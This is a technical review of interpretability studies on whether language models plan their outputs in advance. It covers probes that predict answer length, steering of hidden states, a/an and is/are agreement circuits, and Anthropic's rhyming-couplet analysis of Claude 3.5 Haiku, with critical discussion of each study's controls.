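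A single position can still matter in other tasks. Maar and colleagues changed a model's answer to a question (for example, "whale") by adding a steering vector near the end of the prompt, though steering may not reflect the model's ordinary processing. Such a question has a definite answer, which the model can retrieve as soon as it has processed the question. In a children's story, almost any animal would fit, so the model can wait until that point in the sentence to choose one without making the story worse.

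## Predicting the length of an answer from the end of the prompt

A model has even less need to settle the length of its answer in advance than the animal in a story. At every step it gives some probability to the token that ends the reply. Suppose this probability had a constant value $q$. The average length would then be

$$E[T]=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}n\,q\,(1-q)^{n-1}=\frac{1}{q}$$

Suppose the probability $q$ of ending at each token is 2% for one kind of task and 0.5% for another. Replies would then average 50 tokens for the first and 200 for the second. If the prompt-end state encoded which kind of task the model was facing, a probe could predict both averages even though nothing in the model represented a length. Real ending probabilities vary from token to token, but they can make length predictable in the same way.

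Dong and colleagues' probes ranked answers roughly by length, but comparing them with random order doesn't show how well the prompt's wording alone would have predicted length. Later studies of length have better controls, partly because engineers can use the predictions. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* that servers process requests in batches and waste computation padding short replies to match the longest.

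### What the prompt's wording already predicts

The most thorough of these studies, *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026), sampled answers from three instruction-tuned models on seven datasets. Five contain ordinary questions: school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), multiple-choice questions with reasoning (MMLU-Pro), problems that call for long reasoning (OpenThoughts-1k) and trivia (TriviaQA). In the other two, the model has to count from 0 up to a number $n$ or from $n$ down to 0, with $n$ at most 300, so the prompt determines the exact length of the answer.

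Their prompt-end probe is a single linear map that predicts the answer's length in tokens from the hidden states of every layer at the last prompt token. The table gives the probe's average error divided by the error of always guessing the median length, so a value below 1 means the probe beats that guess.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count up | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
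| Count down | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| GSM8K | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| MATH | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.69 | not run |

The results for the two counting tasks probably differ because the model needs $n$ at different times. It writes $n$ first when counting down, but when counting up it starts at 0 and needs $n$ only to stop at the right point. The probe still removed four fifths of the error for Llama when counting up, so the prompt-end state contained $n$ well before the model needed it. This is a modest result, since $n$ appears in the prompt a couple of short sentences earlier.

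On ordinary questions, the prediction errors were 0.57 to 0.88 times the error from always guessing the same length. These results cover only answers that ended within 1,024 tokens. For Llama, that limit removed less than 0.5% of the answers on GSM8K but about a third on OpenThoughts-1k, where the longest answers are presumably the hardest to predict.

For Llama on GSM8K, Merzouk and colleagues added further comparisons:

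| Prediction based on | Average error, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Median length only | 58.7 |
| Length of the prompt | 52.4 |
| Words in the prompt | 52.0 |
| Length and words together | 50.5 |
| Prompt-end hidden states | 42.3 |
| Other sampled answers to the same prompt | 30.0 to 34.8 |

The probe beat the median, so it has learnt more than the usual length of GSM8K answers. The next three rows come from a linear regression on the prompt's surface features (its length and how often it uses each of up to 5,000 terms). With all of these features, the regression reduced the error by 8.2 tokens, compared with 16.4 for the probe. The regression therefore achieved about half of the probe's gain without running the language model.

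The other half could come from understanding the problem, so it isn't evidence of planning. A list of words doesn't show how the quantities in a problem relate to each other, so the regression can't distinguish a two-step problem from a five-step one with similar vocabulary. Anyone who understood the problem could make a fair guess at the length of its solution, and the prompt-end state surely contains some of that understanding, since the model needs it to begin solving. A fairer baseline for the probe would be a length prediction based on a different model's processing of the same prompt.

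Xie and colleagues provide mixed evidence on whether a model's own hidden states help predict the length of its answer. For answers by Qwen2.5 7B, their predictor, which uses the model's hidden states, had an average error of 103.5 tokens, compared with 228.9 for a widely used method that trains a separate small model on the prompts. This suggests that the model's own states help. But their method also did best at predicting the lengths of answers by GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose hidden states outside researchers cannot read, so it must have used another model's states. In those cases, at least, the advantage came from a better reading of the prompt, not from access to the answering model's plans.

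Raw errors are hard to interpret without baselines of this kind. In *When Will the Tokens End?*, Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that treats the hidden states of layers 8 to 15 as points in a graph. It predicted the number of tokens still to come with an average error of 9.5 tokens for Gemma 7B and 25.4 for Llama 3 8B. Most of Llama's answers were no longer than 150 tokens, so without the error of a constant guess for comparison, we can't tell how much the hidden states contributed. The paper also gives Gemma's relative error as 0.48%, but 9.5 tokens is 0.48% of about 2,000 remaining tokens, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

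The last token of the prompt may also be too narrow a place to look. Xie and colleagues combined the hidden states $h_i$ from all positions of the prompt into one vector,

$$h=\sum_i w_i h_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{H_i}}{\sum_j e^{H_j}}$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of the model's next-token prediction at position $i$, so positions where the model was unsure what came next get more weight. For Qwen2.5 7B, this reduced the average error to 103.5 tokens, compared with 126.6 when they used only the last position. Plain averaging did worse than the last position alone (155.4). Some information about length is thus easier to read elsewhere in the prompt, and later tokens can attend to those positions directly.

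### How much the same prompt leaves open

For the bottom row of the GSM8K comparison, Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each of the 1,319 test problems ten times and measured how far each answer's length was from the median for that problem. The average distance was 30.0 tokens when the median included the answer itself and 34.8 when it came from only the other nine answers. The lowest average error that a predictor could achieve from the prompt alone lies between these values, because the first slightly underestimates it and the second slightly overestimates it. The probe therefore achieved between 57% and 69% of the possible improvement over the constant guess.

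All ten answers start from the same prompt-end state, so the probe reads a typical length for that problem. It cannot read the length of a particular answer, because sampling has not yet determined it. This is consistent with the earlier argument that pretraining does not reward settling on one continuation.

Answers to a school maths problem vary relatively little in length, while replies to an ordinary chat prompt vary more. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) collected 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from real conversations. On average, the 90th-percentile length was 4.62 times the median for the same prompt, and the 99th-percentile length was 10.77 times the median. If the median reply to a question had 100 tokens, one in ten might run past 460. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) sampled 500 prompts 16 times each, half with a fixed system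 prompt and half without, and found that the system prompt typically shortened the replies and often made their lengths more alike. The GSM8K experiment also used a system prompt, which told Llama to solve problems step by step.

A single sampled word may account for part of the spread in length. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) examines models that reason in writing, where "Okay" and "Alright" tend to open long reasoning and "To" and "First" tend to open short reasoning. To test whether the first token still matters later, it swaps that token for one of the other kind, keeps the next 50 to 200 tokens unchanged, and samples the rest. It describes the first token's influence on length as persistent. If so, much of an answer's length can depend on a token sampled after the prompt-end state is complete.

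### Revising the estimate while writing

Merzouk and colleagues also trained a probe to predict, at every position in the answer, how many tokens were left. They compared it with a countdown that starts from the prompt-end prediction and subtracts one for each token written. If the model fixed a length at the start and kept to it, it would be hard for the probe to predict better than the countdown. The probe did better in 10 of the 14 combinations of model and ordinary dataset. For Llama on GSM8K, the probe's error was 0.52 times that of the constant guess, compared with 0.63 times for the countdown. On trivia questions, Llama's countdown was no better than the constant guess (1.00), while the probe's relative error was 0.82.

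The improvement is expected, since each sampled token rules out some possible answers. Xie and colleagues found the same with samples from reinforcement learning, where updating the prediction during writing cut the error from 95.2 to 80.9 tokens. Most of the gain came in the first few steps.

Predicting the number of tokens left depends mostly on knowing how far the answer has progressed. In one control, Merzouk and colleagues shuffled the true remaining lengths within each answer before training a probe. This probe could learn each answer's average remaining length but nothing about position, and its error was 67.6 tokens, barely below the 70.2 obtained by always guessing the same number. The probe trained on unshuffled values had an error of 34.5. Recognising that a solution has reached its final line takes no foresight, so accurate predictions made partway through an answer are weak evidence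 about what the model encodes at the end of the prompt.

The same caution applies to transfer between datasets, because those tests used the remaining-length probe. Probes trained on one ordinary dataset and tested on another dataset, ordinary or counting, beat the constant guess in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on counting datasets and tested on ordinary ones beat it in none of 22 cases. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on counting can rely on any direction that reflects the number in the prompt, whereas one trained on ordinary questions must use a direction that relates to length more generally.

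Even the successful transfers were uneven. With Llama, a probe trained on OpenThoughts-1k had 0.77 times the constant guess's error on MMLU-Pro but 1.54 times its error on GSM8K. The constant guess has an advantage because it uses the median of the test dataset, while the transferred probe was trained on a different dataset. A probe that ranked all the answers correctly by length but predicted 100 tokens too many for each would count as a failure. Dong and colleagues' probes transferred better partly because they were scored by rank correlation, which errors of that kind don't affect.

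The probe's prediction of how many tokens remain tends to rise when the model writes "Wait". In one example, Qwen3 4B had just stated in bold type that someone was 25 years old. At the "5", the probe predicted that about 6 more tokens would follow, but 807 did. The model then wrote "Wait - that can't be right", and at "Wait" the prediction jumped from 71 tokens to 277. Over 55 such cases on GSM8K, the prediction rose by 72.8 tokens on average. At comparable points in other answers it fell by 0.7, roughly as expected from a countdown.

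The jump in predicted length at "Wait" could mean that the model had noticed a mistake and extended its plan, or that the probe had learnt during training that long stretches of text tend to follow the word. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, which their comparison points cannot rule out because they did not contain "Wait". Comparing cases of "Wait" with each other could help separate the two explanations by showing whether the prediction rises further when a longer correction follows. Also, 53 of the 55 cases came from the quarter of answers on which the probe was least accurate.

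The probe's failure before the "Wait" is more informative about planning. The model was about to write 800 more tokens, but the probe detected no sign of them. This was one of the worst predictions in the data, chosen as an illustration, and the information may have existed in a form that a linear probe could not read. But the failure is what we would expect if the model had to write an answer and check it before it could make the correction that added the length.

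### Length so far and length requested

Some research on length in hidden states looks at how much a model has already written rather than how much it will write. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had models shorten sentences and trained small networks to predict, from a model's internal states, how many tokens it had written so far. Predictions from the second layer's attention outputs explained up to 99% of the variation. A model could keep this running count without having a target length.

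In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of length information in Qwen2.5 7B. At the last token of a response, its length could be decoded from about layer 2 onward, in line with the earlier result. At the first token, the eventual length could be decoded only from about layer 10. This difference makes sense if counting positions is simple but estimating a future length requires processing the request first. In Merzouk and colleagues' layer-by-layer test on Qwen3 4B, most of the improvement came in the middle third of the network, early enough for later positions to use the information in the layers above.

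The prompts in the LARFT experiments state how long the response should be, from 10 to 4,000 words. Zhang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|L-c|}{c}\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of words written and $c$ the number requested. They also trained the models to count the words in their own finished responses. The combination cut Qwen2.5 7B's average deviation score from 31.0 to 10.8 on one benchmark, and it made the eventual length easier to read at the first token than in any of the comparison models.

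This fits the prediction that rewarding whole answers should make early states more informative about them, but there is a simpler explanation. If a model follows length instructions, its response length is close to the number in the prompt, so a probe that decodes that number will predict the length well. The same probe would predict length poorly for a model that doesn't follow them, even if both models represented the request equally clearly.

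Training only on word counting barely changed how well the models followed length instructions. Scores went from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5 3B and from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama 3.2 3B. When reinforcement learning followed the counting training, scores were on average 3.9 points higher than with reinforcement learning alone. Learning to measure length is evidently separate from learning to write to a required length.

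### Whether steering reaches a plan made at the start

Merzouk and colleagues tested whether their length direction affects what the model writes. They took the part of the remaining-length probe that reads one layer, scaled it to unit length, and added a multiple $\alpha$ of it to that layer's hidden states at every position while Llama solved the GSM8K test problems. At layer 24 of 32, the results were orderly:

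| $\alpha$ | Average length, in tokens | Typical ratio to unsteered length |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 155 | 0.65 |
| −4 | 213 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 227 | 1.00 |
| +4 | 240 | 1.05 |
| +8 | 283 | 1.21 |

The text remained fairly likely under the unsteered model, and at most 2.1% of answers ran to the 1,024-token limit. But the team chose this layer and range after seeing all the results. Setting $\alpha$ to +4 at layer 8 made the answers shorter instead of longer, and at layer 16, 67% of them reached the limit. The team did not measure whether the steered answers were still correct. They also did not try adding random directions of the same size, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the model in general, although a general disturbance would not obviously shorten answers in one direction and lengthen them in the other.

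Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found larger effects and drew a stronger conclusion. They studied models that reason in writing before they answer. A linear probe on the hidden state just before the reasoning began predicted the number of reasoning tokens on MATH problems with a correlation above 0.8. They then subtracted the average hidden state for the easiest problems from the average for each of the four harder levels. The resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction and were longer for harder problems. The paper interprets this as a direction along which the model sets its amount of reasoning in advance.

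Steering along this direction strongly affected reasoning length and accuracy on graduate-level science questions. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 1,022 reasoning tokens with the strongest negative steering, 6,998 without steering and 8,380 with the strongest positive steering. Its accuracy was 6%, 34% and 40% respectively. The pattern did not hold for the 14-billion-parameter version, where strong negative and strong positive steering both shortened the reasoning.

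By construction, the direction separates hard problems from easy ones, so it may represent difficulty, which the model then takes into account whenever it could stop or check its work again. Sheng and colleagues found that positive steering lowers the score of the token that ends the reasoning, and negative steering raises it. They argue that this is a result of planning rather than the whole mechanism, because directly multiplying that token's score by a constant gave erratic results. But multiplication changes a large score much more than a small one, so adding a constant would have imitated steering more fairly. Negative steering also made "Alright" less likely. This is one of the words that *Beyond the Opening* associates with long reasoning, so steering may work partly by changing the opening.

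Both teams steered at every position, so neither tested the prompt-end state on its own. In the simple model with a constant ending probability, raising that probability by half at each step cuts the average length by a third, even though that model has no plan. These experiments show that researchers can adjust length while the model writes, but not that the model fixes it beforehand. Similarly, Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their results because steering along a direction doesn't show whether the model uses that direction when it isn't steered.

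A footnote by Moon and colleagues comes closest to testing whether the length is set before the model starts writing. They could change the length of summaries by multiplying the values of a few second-layer units at all output positions. In one example, a factor of −10 turned a 7-word summary into a 19-word one. Doing this only at the first output token was ineffective. This is some evidence against a length fixed at the outset, but the units were selected because they track how much the model has written, and at the first token it has written almost nothing.

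A better test would change a direction that predicts the answer's length, and only at the end of the prompt. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) shows that this kind of intervention is feasible. It applies existing steering directions over a short span that begins at the final prompt token, and finds that this can alter the text generated after the steering stops. Hanna and Ameisen's patching method would also work. It would copy the end-of-prompt states from a problem that usually gets a long solution into the run for one that usually gets a short solution. Each run would need many samples, because two answers to the same problem often differ by dozens of tokens even without any intervention.

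## Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

The choice between "a" and "an" is a cleaner test of early representation than length. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the correct article depends on a noun that the model has not written yet. The article is the first output token, so the model must have worked out anything it knows about the noun by then while processing the prompt. The test is also easy to score, because there are only two articles and the researcher knows which noun to look for. Changing the model's representation of that noun should change the article.

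*We found an neuron in GPT-2*, a blog post about a hackathon project, describes an early search for the mechanism. The researchers struggled to find any prompt that made GPT-2 predict "an", and gave up on the smallest version of the model. Given a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", GPT-2 Large assigned "an" a probability of 64%. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", the model predicted "a" instead. They then restored the original activations piece by piece, and found that restoring a single neuron in layer 31 recovered half of the difference between the scores of the two articles. That neuron raises the score of "an", but this doesn't explain how the model determines when to use "an". The prompt also contains the word "apple", so the model didn't have to come up with the noun.

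### Three agreement tasks

Hanna and Ameisen wrote prompts that describe a noun without naming it. Their a/an set has 458 descriptions of professions and everyday objects. Each follows one solved example, because without it the models did not answer with an article and a noun. Two further sets test the same dependence on a later word, using "is" and "are" before a number and the Spanish articles "el" and "la" before a noun. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and examined the internal computation of those with up to 14 billion.

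| Task | Prompt and expected continuation | Less common form | How often models got the less common form right |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is → an accountant | "an" (105 of 458) | Never at 0.6B and 1.7B, rising to over 80% at 14B |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there → is 1 | "is" | Poor up to 4B, perfect from 8B |
| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es → el pulpo | "la" (188 of 411) | Rises with size but never exceeds 60% |

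The last column gives recall, which is the share of examples requiring a given form for which the model predicts that form. Overall accuracy would be misleading because a model that always wrote "a", as the two smallest models did, would be right 77% of the time.

The small models fail on is/are even though they can subtract. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number. When they supplied the wrong verb, the smaller models still gave the right number, writing things like "there are 1 dog". The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters made many more mistakes after a wrong verb because they tended to change the number to match it, often writing 1 after a wrong "is". So a small model can work out the number by the time it has to write it. These results don't show whether it had the number before the verb and failed to use it, or only did the subtraction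 afterwards.

Models above 4 billion parameters also produced the expected noun more than 80% of the time when given the correct article. When given the wrong article, the best models still produced that noun in 30% to 40% of cases, even though the result was ungrammatical. In the other cases they may have switched to a noun that fitted the article, such as "bookkeeper" after "a", as we would expect if they had represented more than one candidate noun.

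### How to build and read a feature circuit

To see what the models compute at the word "is", Hanna and Ameisen built a feature circuit for each prompt. They replace every MLP with its transcoder, plus a correction equal to the transcoder's error on that prompt. The new network gives the same output as the original, but only for that one prompt. They then freeze the attention patterns and the factors that the model uses to rescale its hidden states. With these fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, and they can calculate it exactly. In slightly simplified notation, the strength of the connection from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

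$$A_{s\to t}=z_s\,e_t^{\top}J_{s\to t}\,d_s$$

$z_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is the vector the source adds to the hidden state per unit of activation, and $e_t$ is the vector that determines what the target responds to. The matrix $J_{s\to t}$ carries the source's contribution to the target's location, either straight up through the layers or across positions through the frozen attention. It excludes routes through other features, which have their own connections in the graph. For an output token, $e_t$ is the vector the model uses to score that token, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary.

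The transcoders have 163,840 features per layer, so the team limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential. To make a graph readable, they prune it to the features that account for 80% of the total influence and the connections that account for 98%. A person then inspects the remaining features, groups those with similar meanings, and labels the groups. The calculation takes a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model, but labelling takes longer, and the team labelled only some of the circuits by hand.

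In that model's circuit for the accountant prompt, features for accounting are active at the final "is". They strengthen features that promote tokens starting with "acc", which strengthen features that promote "an". The accounting features appear to respond to the concept in any text, so nothing in the circuit marks the accountant as a goal. Hanna and Ameisen count them as planning features because they are active before the noun and affect the word in front of it.

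The circuits also suggest why some models fail. The two smallest models seldom had any planning features active on "an" examples. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, whose circuits Hanna and Ameisen call "nascent", had many active when they chose correctly and far fewer when they didn't. When a mid-sized model wrongly writes "a", it often seems not to have activated the noun strongly enough by the word "is". The 14-billion-parameter model had nearly as many active planning features when it was wrong as when it was right, so its errors probably arise at a later step.

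### Removing and amplifying the noun

The team automatically selected planning features for the interventions. A feature qualified if it was active at "is" and either promoted the expected noun (or its first part) or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. The team set these features to zero on examples that a model had got right and multiplied them by five on examples that it had got wrong.

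Setting the features to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct, and multiplying them made it much more likely. Both changes had the same effects in the mid-sized models. On examples that required "a", neither change had much effect. This makes sense if a model writes "a" by default unless something about the noun makes "an" more likely. If so, a correct "a" is hardly any evidence that the model has already encoded a noun.

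As a control, the team intervened on the same number of randomly chosen active features. Multiplying these did not help, and zeroing them only occasionally did harm. This rules out the possibility that any similar intervention would have the same effect, but it is a limited check because most random features have nothing to do with the noun. A harder test is to swap one noun for another and see whether the earlier word changes to match. Hanna and Ameisen did this in Chinese, which needs a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". They suppressed the planning features of one sentence and added those of another, using every combination of ten sentences. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the measure word changed to the one for the new noun 52.2% of the time, compared with about 20% in the smallest model. Ten sentences is a very small set, but the effect is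 specific to the noun.

An accountant feature might promote "an" only because the vector it adds to the hidden state happens to resemble the one the model uses to score "an". To test this, the team changed the planning features while holding all other features at their original values. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying them by five now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an". In Chinese, about half of the effect remained, perhaps because a measure word is often close in meaning to its noun.

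These interventions measured only the word before the noun. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of forward planning also requires the representation to cause the noun itself. Their evidence for this comes from a separate experiment that amplified the same features while models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. So the features can produce the noun, and on the original prompts they affect the article. A stronger demonstration would remove the "accountant" features at the word "is" and show both the article and the noun changing in the same reply.

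The interventions had almost no effect on the choice between "el" and "la". The models had few planning features on these prompts, and those that were active tended to represent the noun in English. The English word "octopus" has no grammatical gender, so a model would still need to retrieve the Spanish word, or at least its gender, to choose the article. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is not good enough at languages other than English and Chinese.

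### The objection that "an accountant" is one learned phrase

A model might store "an accountant" as a single unit. Writing "an" would then be like writing the first token of a long word, which hardly anyone would call planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the interventions also work on "there is 1 dog left", where a stored unit is much less plausible. This is a reasonable answer, since the model has to subtract to get the 1. However, 1 is the only answer in the set that takes "is", and planning features were more common for 1 than for larger numbers. "There is 1" could be a familiar sequence that the model starts as soon as it has the answer.

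Invented nouns are a better test, because a model can't have memorised phrases that contain them. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained a linear classifier to separate the vectors of words that follow "a" from those of words that follow "an". They trained it only on words whose first letter indicates the correct article, then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". For Llama 3.2 3B, the classifier got all 41 exceptions right, so the direction it found reflects sound and not just spelling.

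They then generated 500 random vectors that resembled those of real words overall but matched none of them. They used each one as an invented word in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___" and had the models translate the sentence into English. When a vector's component along the sound direction was typical of words starting with a consonant, the models almost always wrote "a". When the researchers changed only that component to a value typical of words starting with a vowel, the models mostly wrote "an". The models had evidently learnt something like a rule. But the noun was in the prompt, like the apple in the GPT-2 experiment, so this doesn't test whether a model can retrieve a noun from memory before choosing the article.

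Kim and Lee trained a linear map on Wikipedia passages to predict the word after an article from the model's hidden state just before the article. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the correct word was among the map's top five guesses about 90% of the time at the best layer. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the figure was 81.8%, compared with 45.1% when the word in between was a random word instead of an article. They used only passages where the model's top predictions were correct for both the article and the next word, so the nouns were unusually predictable.

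They also moved the hidden state along the sound direction to the average value for the other article. At the best layer, this flipped 84% to 90% of the articles in the smaller models and 86.1% in the largest. Kim and Lee conclude that the model forecasts the noun and uses its sound to choose the article. That may be right, but the flips occurred only in late layers, where the state must already encode the choice of article, so the intervention could have changed that choice directly. Because the researchers counted only changes of article, the experiment also doesn't show that the intervention changed the noun the model forecast.

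The same methods worked in French and Italian, with models trained for those languages. Steering flipped 74.9% of the French forms and 66.3% of the Italian ones. This makes the Spanish failure look more like a weakness of Qwen-3, though not conclusively. The French test contrasted "le" or "la" with "l'", and the Italian one contrasted "un" with "uno". Both choices depend on the sound of the next word, whereas the Spanish choice between "el" and "la" depends mostly on its gender.

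### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested the same dependence without transcoders, which allowed them to cover 23 models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose ten nouns that take "an" and ten that take "a", and matched them by type, such as "elephant" with "whale" and "eye" with "heart". Using each match in both directions gave 20 pairs. For each noun, they used 13 questions to compute steering vectors and 5 for testing, all strongly suggesting that noun. They also wrote 7 neutral questions per pair, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

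To steer from "elephant" to "whale", they take the average hidden state for the 13 whale questions, subtract the average for the 13 elephant questions, and multiply the difference by 1.5. Both averages come from the same position and layer. Features the two sets share, such as their format, largely cancel out. They then add the result to the hidden state of a new elephant question at that position and layer only, so it can affect the answer only through later layers and later tokens that attend to that position.

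They tried steering at the last word of the question, the question mark and the line break after it, and reported the best combination of position and layer for each model. Steering made the target noun more frequent. On suggestive questions, the steered model gave that noun only a fraction as often as when the question called for it, but steering worked better on neutral questions. In all 23 models, the articles shifted in the expected direction. For example, steering an elephant question towards "whale" made "an" rarer and "a" more common. Since the article comes first, steering at the question must have affected the model's output before it wrote any noun.

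Whether the vector represents the noun is less clear. The average difference between elephant questions and whale questions also includes their other differences, such as land and sea. Adding it may make the model process the question as if it were about a whale, and the model might compute the answer afterwards. In most cases the most effective position was the last word of the question, where the model is still processing the question, which supports this reading. The prompt also continues with "Answer:" after the steered positions, so the model has several more tokens to compute the noun. It has probably done so by the time it writes the article, but the steering doesn't show where.

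Maar and colleagues also tried a version of the is/are task on Gemma 3 27B, the strongest model in their study. The model had to say, for instance, how many keys remained, in a reply that began "Now there". The correct number was always 1 or 3. On questions with the answer 1, steering towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3. On questions with the answer 3, steering towards 1 produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and the number 1 in 9.0%. Steering had a far larger effect on one question, producing "is" in 93% of replies and the number 1 in 58%. If that was one of the ten test questions with the answer 3, it alone accounts for nearly all the switches to "is".

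The team's control is more informative. When they put "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never answered 1. So where steering did produce a 1, it must have changed something about the number and not only the verb. But the verb also shifted from "is" to "are" without any change in the number, which suggests that the vector can affect the verb alone. The team calls the evidence for planning in this task suggestive, which seems about right.

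### Why the two papers disagree about model size

Hanna and Ameisen report that only models with at least 14 billion parameters consistently succeed on their simple tasks, whereas Maar and colleagues find implicit planning in models with as few as 1 billion. These results conflict less than they appear to, because Hanna and Ameisen also find partial mechanisms at 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Maar and colleagues find weaker effects in smaller models, which they describe as consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's paper.

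Much of the difference comes from what each team counts. Hanna and Ameisen's main figure measures whether a model chooses the right article unaided. Maar and colleagues test whether steering changes how often each article appears. Suppose a small model writes "an" only 30% of the time when the answer is "elephant", and steering it towards "whale" lowers this to 15%. The model would do badly on Hanna and Ameisen's measure, but Maar and colleagues would count the drop as evidence of planning.

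The prompts also differ. Maar and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three small models had answered correctly. They also put two solved examples before each question, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", so the model had just seen both articles. Hanna and Ameisen gave one randomly chosen example, which would have "a" about three times in four, and this probably encourages a small model to fall back on its default. Kim and Lee's three smaller models had at most 3 billion parameters, yet for each one the researchers found 50,000 Wikipedia passages where it correctly predicted "an". Small models can evidently choose "an" when the context is strong enough.

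*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* examines Gemma 2 2B on short programming problems, including one that asks it to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The solution ends with an instruction to sort by item 1, since Python counts from 0. Just before the model writes the comma that introduces this instruction, a feature that promotes the token "1" is already active. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared. The comma plays the same role here as "an" does before "accountant", but the planned token is several tokens away. On other problems the same model showed no such planning, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next. The size at which planning begins probably depends on the model family and the task.

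Further training after pretraining has no consistent effect. The base versions of Qwen-3 did slightly better than the tuned ones on a/an, but the tuned versions did much better on is/are. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to training data, since the a/an task resembles ordinary text and the is/are task involves arithmetic. Maar and colleagues found that steering had a stronger effect on tuned models than on base models when the question was neutral. This is what we would expect if training on whole answers makes early states determine more of the reply, but the comparison doesn't separate reinforcement learning from other kinds of tuning.

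### From one noun to a whole answer

When the answer is a single noun, these experiments cover the whole answer. If "accountant" is active at the end of the prompt and causes the model to write "an", the model represents its answer before the first output token. There is good evidence of this for Qwen-3 14B, and it contradicts the claim that a model represents nothing beyond the next token.

The experiments establish much less about longer answers. The noun comes immediately after the article, which is the shortest distance that Hanna and Ameisen's definition of forward planning allows. Knowing the noun also helps the model predict the very next token, whereas a word in the third sentence of a reply usually has no effect on the first word, so the model loses little by choosing it later. Hanna and Ameisen also found that different tasks rely on different circuits, and they expect models to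 learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the cases that are common and matter most to the training loss. Articles are among the most common words in English, so a model that plans for them may not plan for anything else.

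## Rhyming couplets: where the planned rhyme is held and whether it is used

A rhyming couplet tests planning over a longer distance than the choice between "a" and "an". The first line sets the sound that the second should end on, but the model typically has to write about eight tokens before it gets there. It could choose the last word at once and write towards it, or start the line without a chosen ending and look for a rhyme near the end. Several teams have tried to find out which strategy language models use. Their answers differ, partly because they altered the models at different positions and defined success differently.

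### The rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight model at the time. The prompt was the heading "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". With greedy decoding, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

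To find out where "rabbit" came from, the team built a feature circuit with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. Much of the circuit was at the line break, the token that ends both the first line and the prompt. The team had expected improvisation, in which topic and rhyme features would combine at the last moment to favour "rabbit". Features active at "it" strengthened features for words with a similar ending, and these strengthened features for "rabbit" and "habit". The state at the end of the prompt therefore contained two candidates for a word that the model had yet to reach. This fits the earlier argument that pretraining rewards a state that represents several likely continuations.

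The team then tested the features by altering them at one token position at a time. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This made "green" a likely last word only when they did it at the line break. Comparing positions is a useful control, because a feature that simply forced the model to write "green" should have worked at least as well nearer the end of the line.

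In further runs, they let the model rewrite the whole line under the intervention, sampling 500 versions each time. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote lines that led to "habit" instead, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit" (cited by Maar and colleagues). In the circuit for the word "like", the "rabbit" features strengthened features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. In this couplet, then, a representation of the last word helped to cause both that word and the words leading up to it, which meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning.

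The team also injected either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which reads well but doesn't rhyme. Other results were more strained, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude. One of the published successes for "rabbit" actually ends in "a timid hare", so the "rabbit" feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

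These injections show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can write towards a word represented at the line break. They are weaker evidence of what it usually does, because neither injected word in the published examples rhymes with the first line, and the model would have been unlikely to choose either unaided. Suppressing a word the model had represented on its own is closer to its ordinary processing, but the detailed evidence from suppression comes from one couplet.

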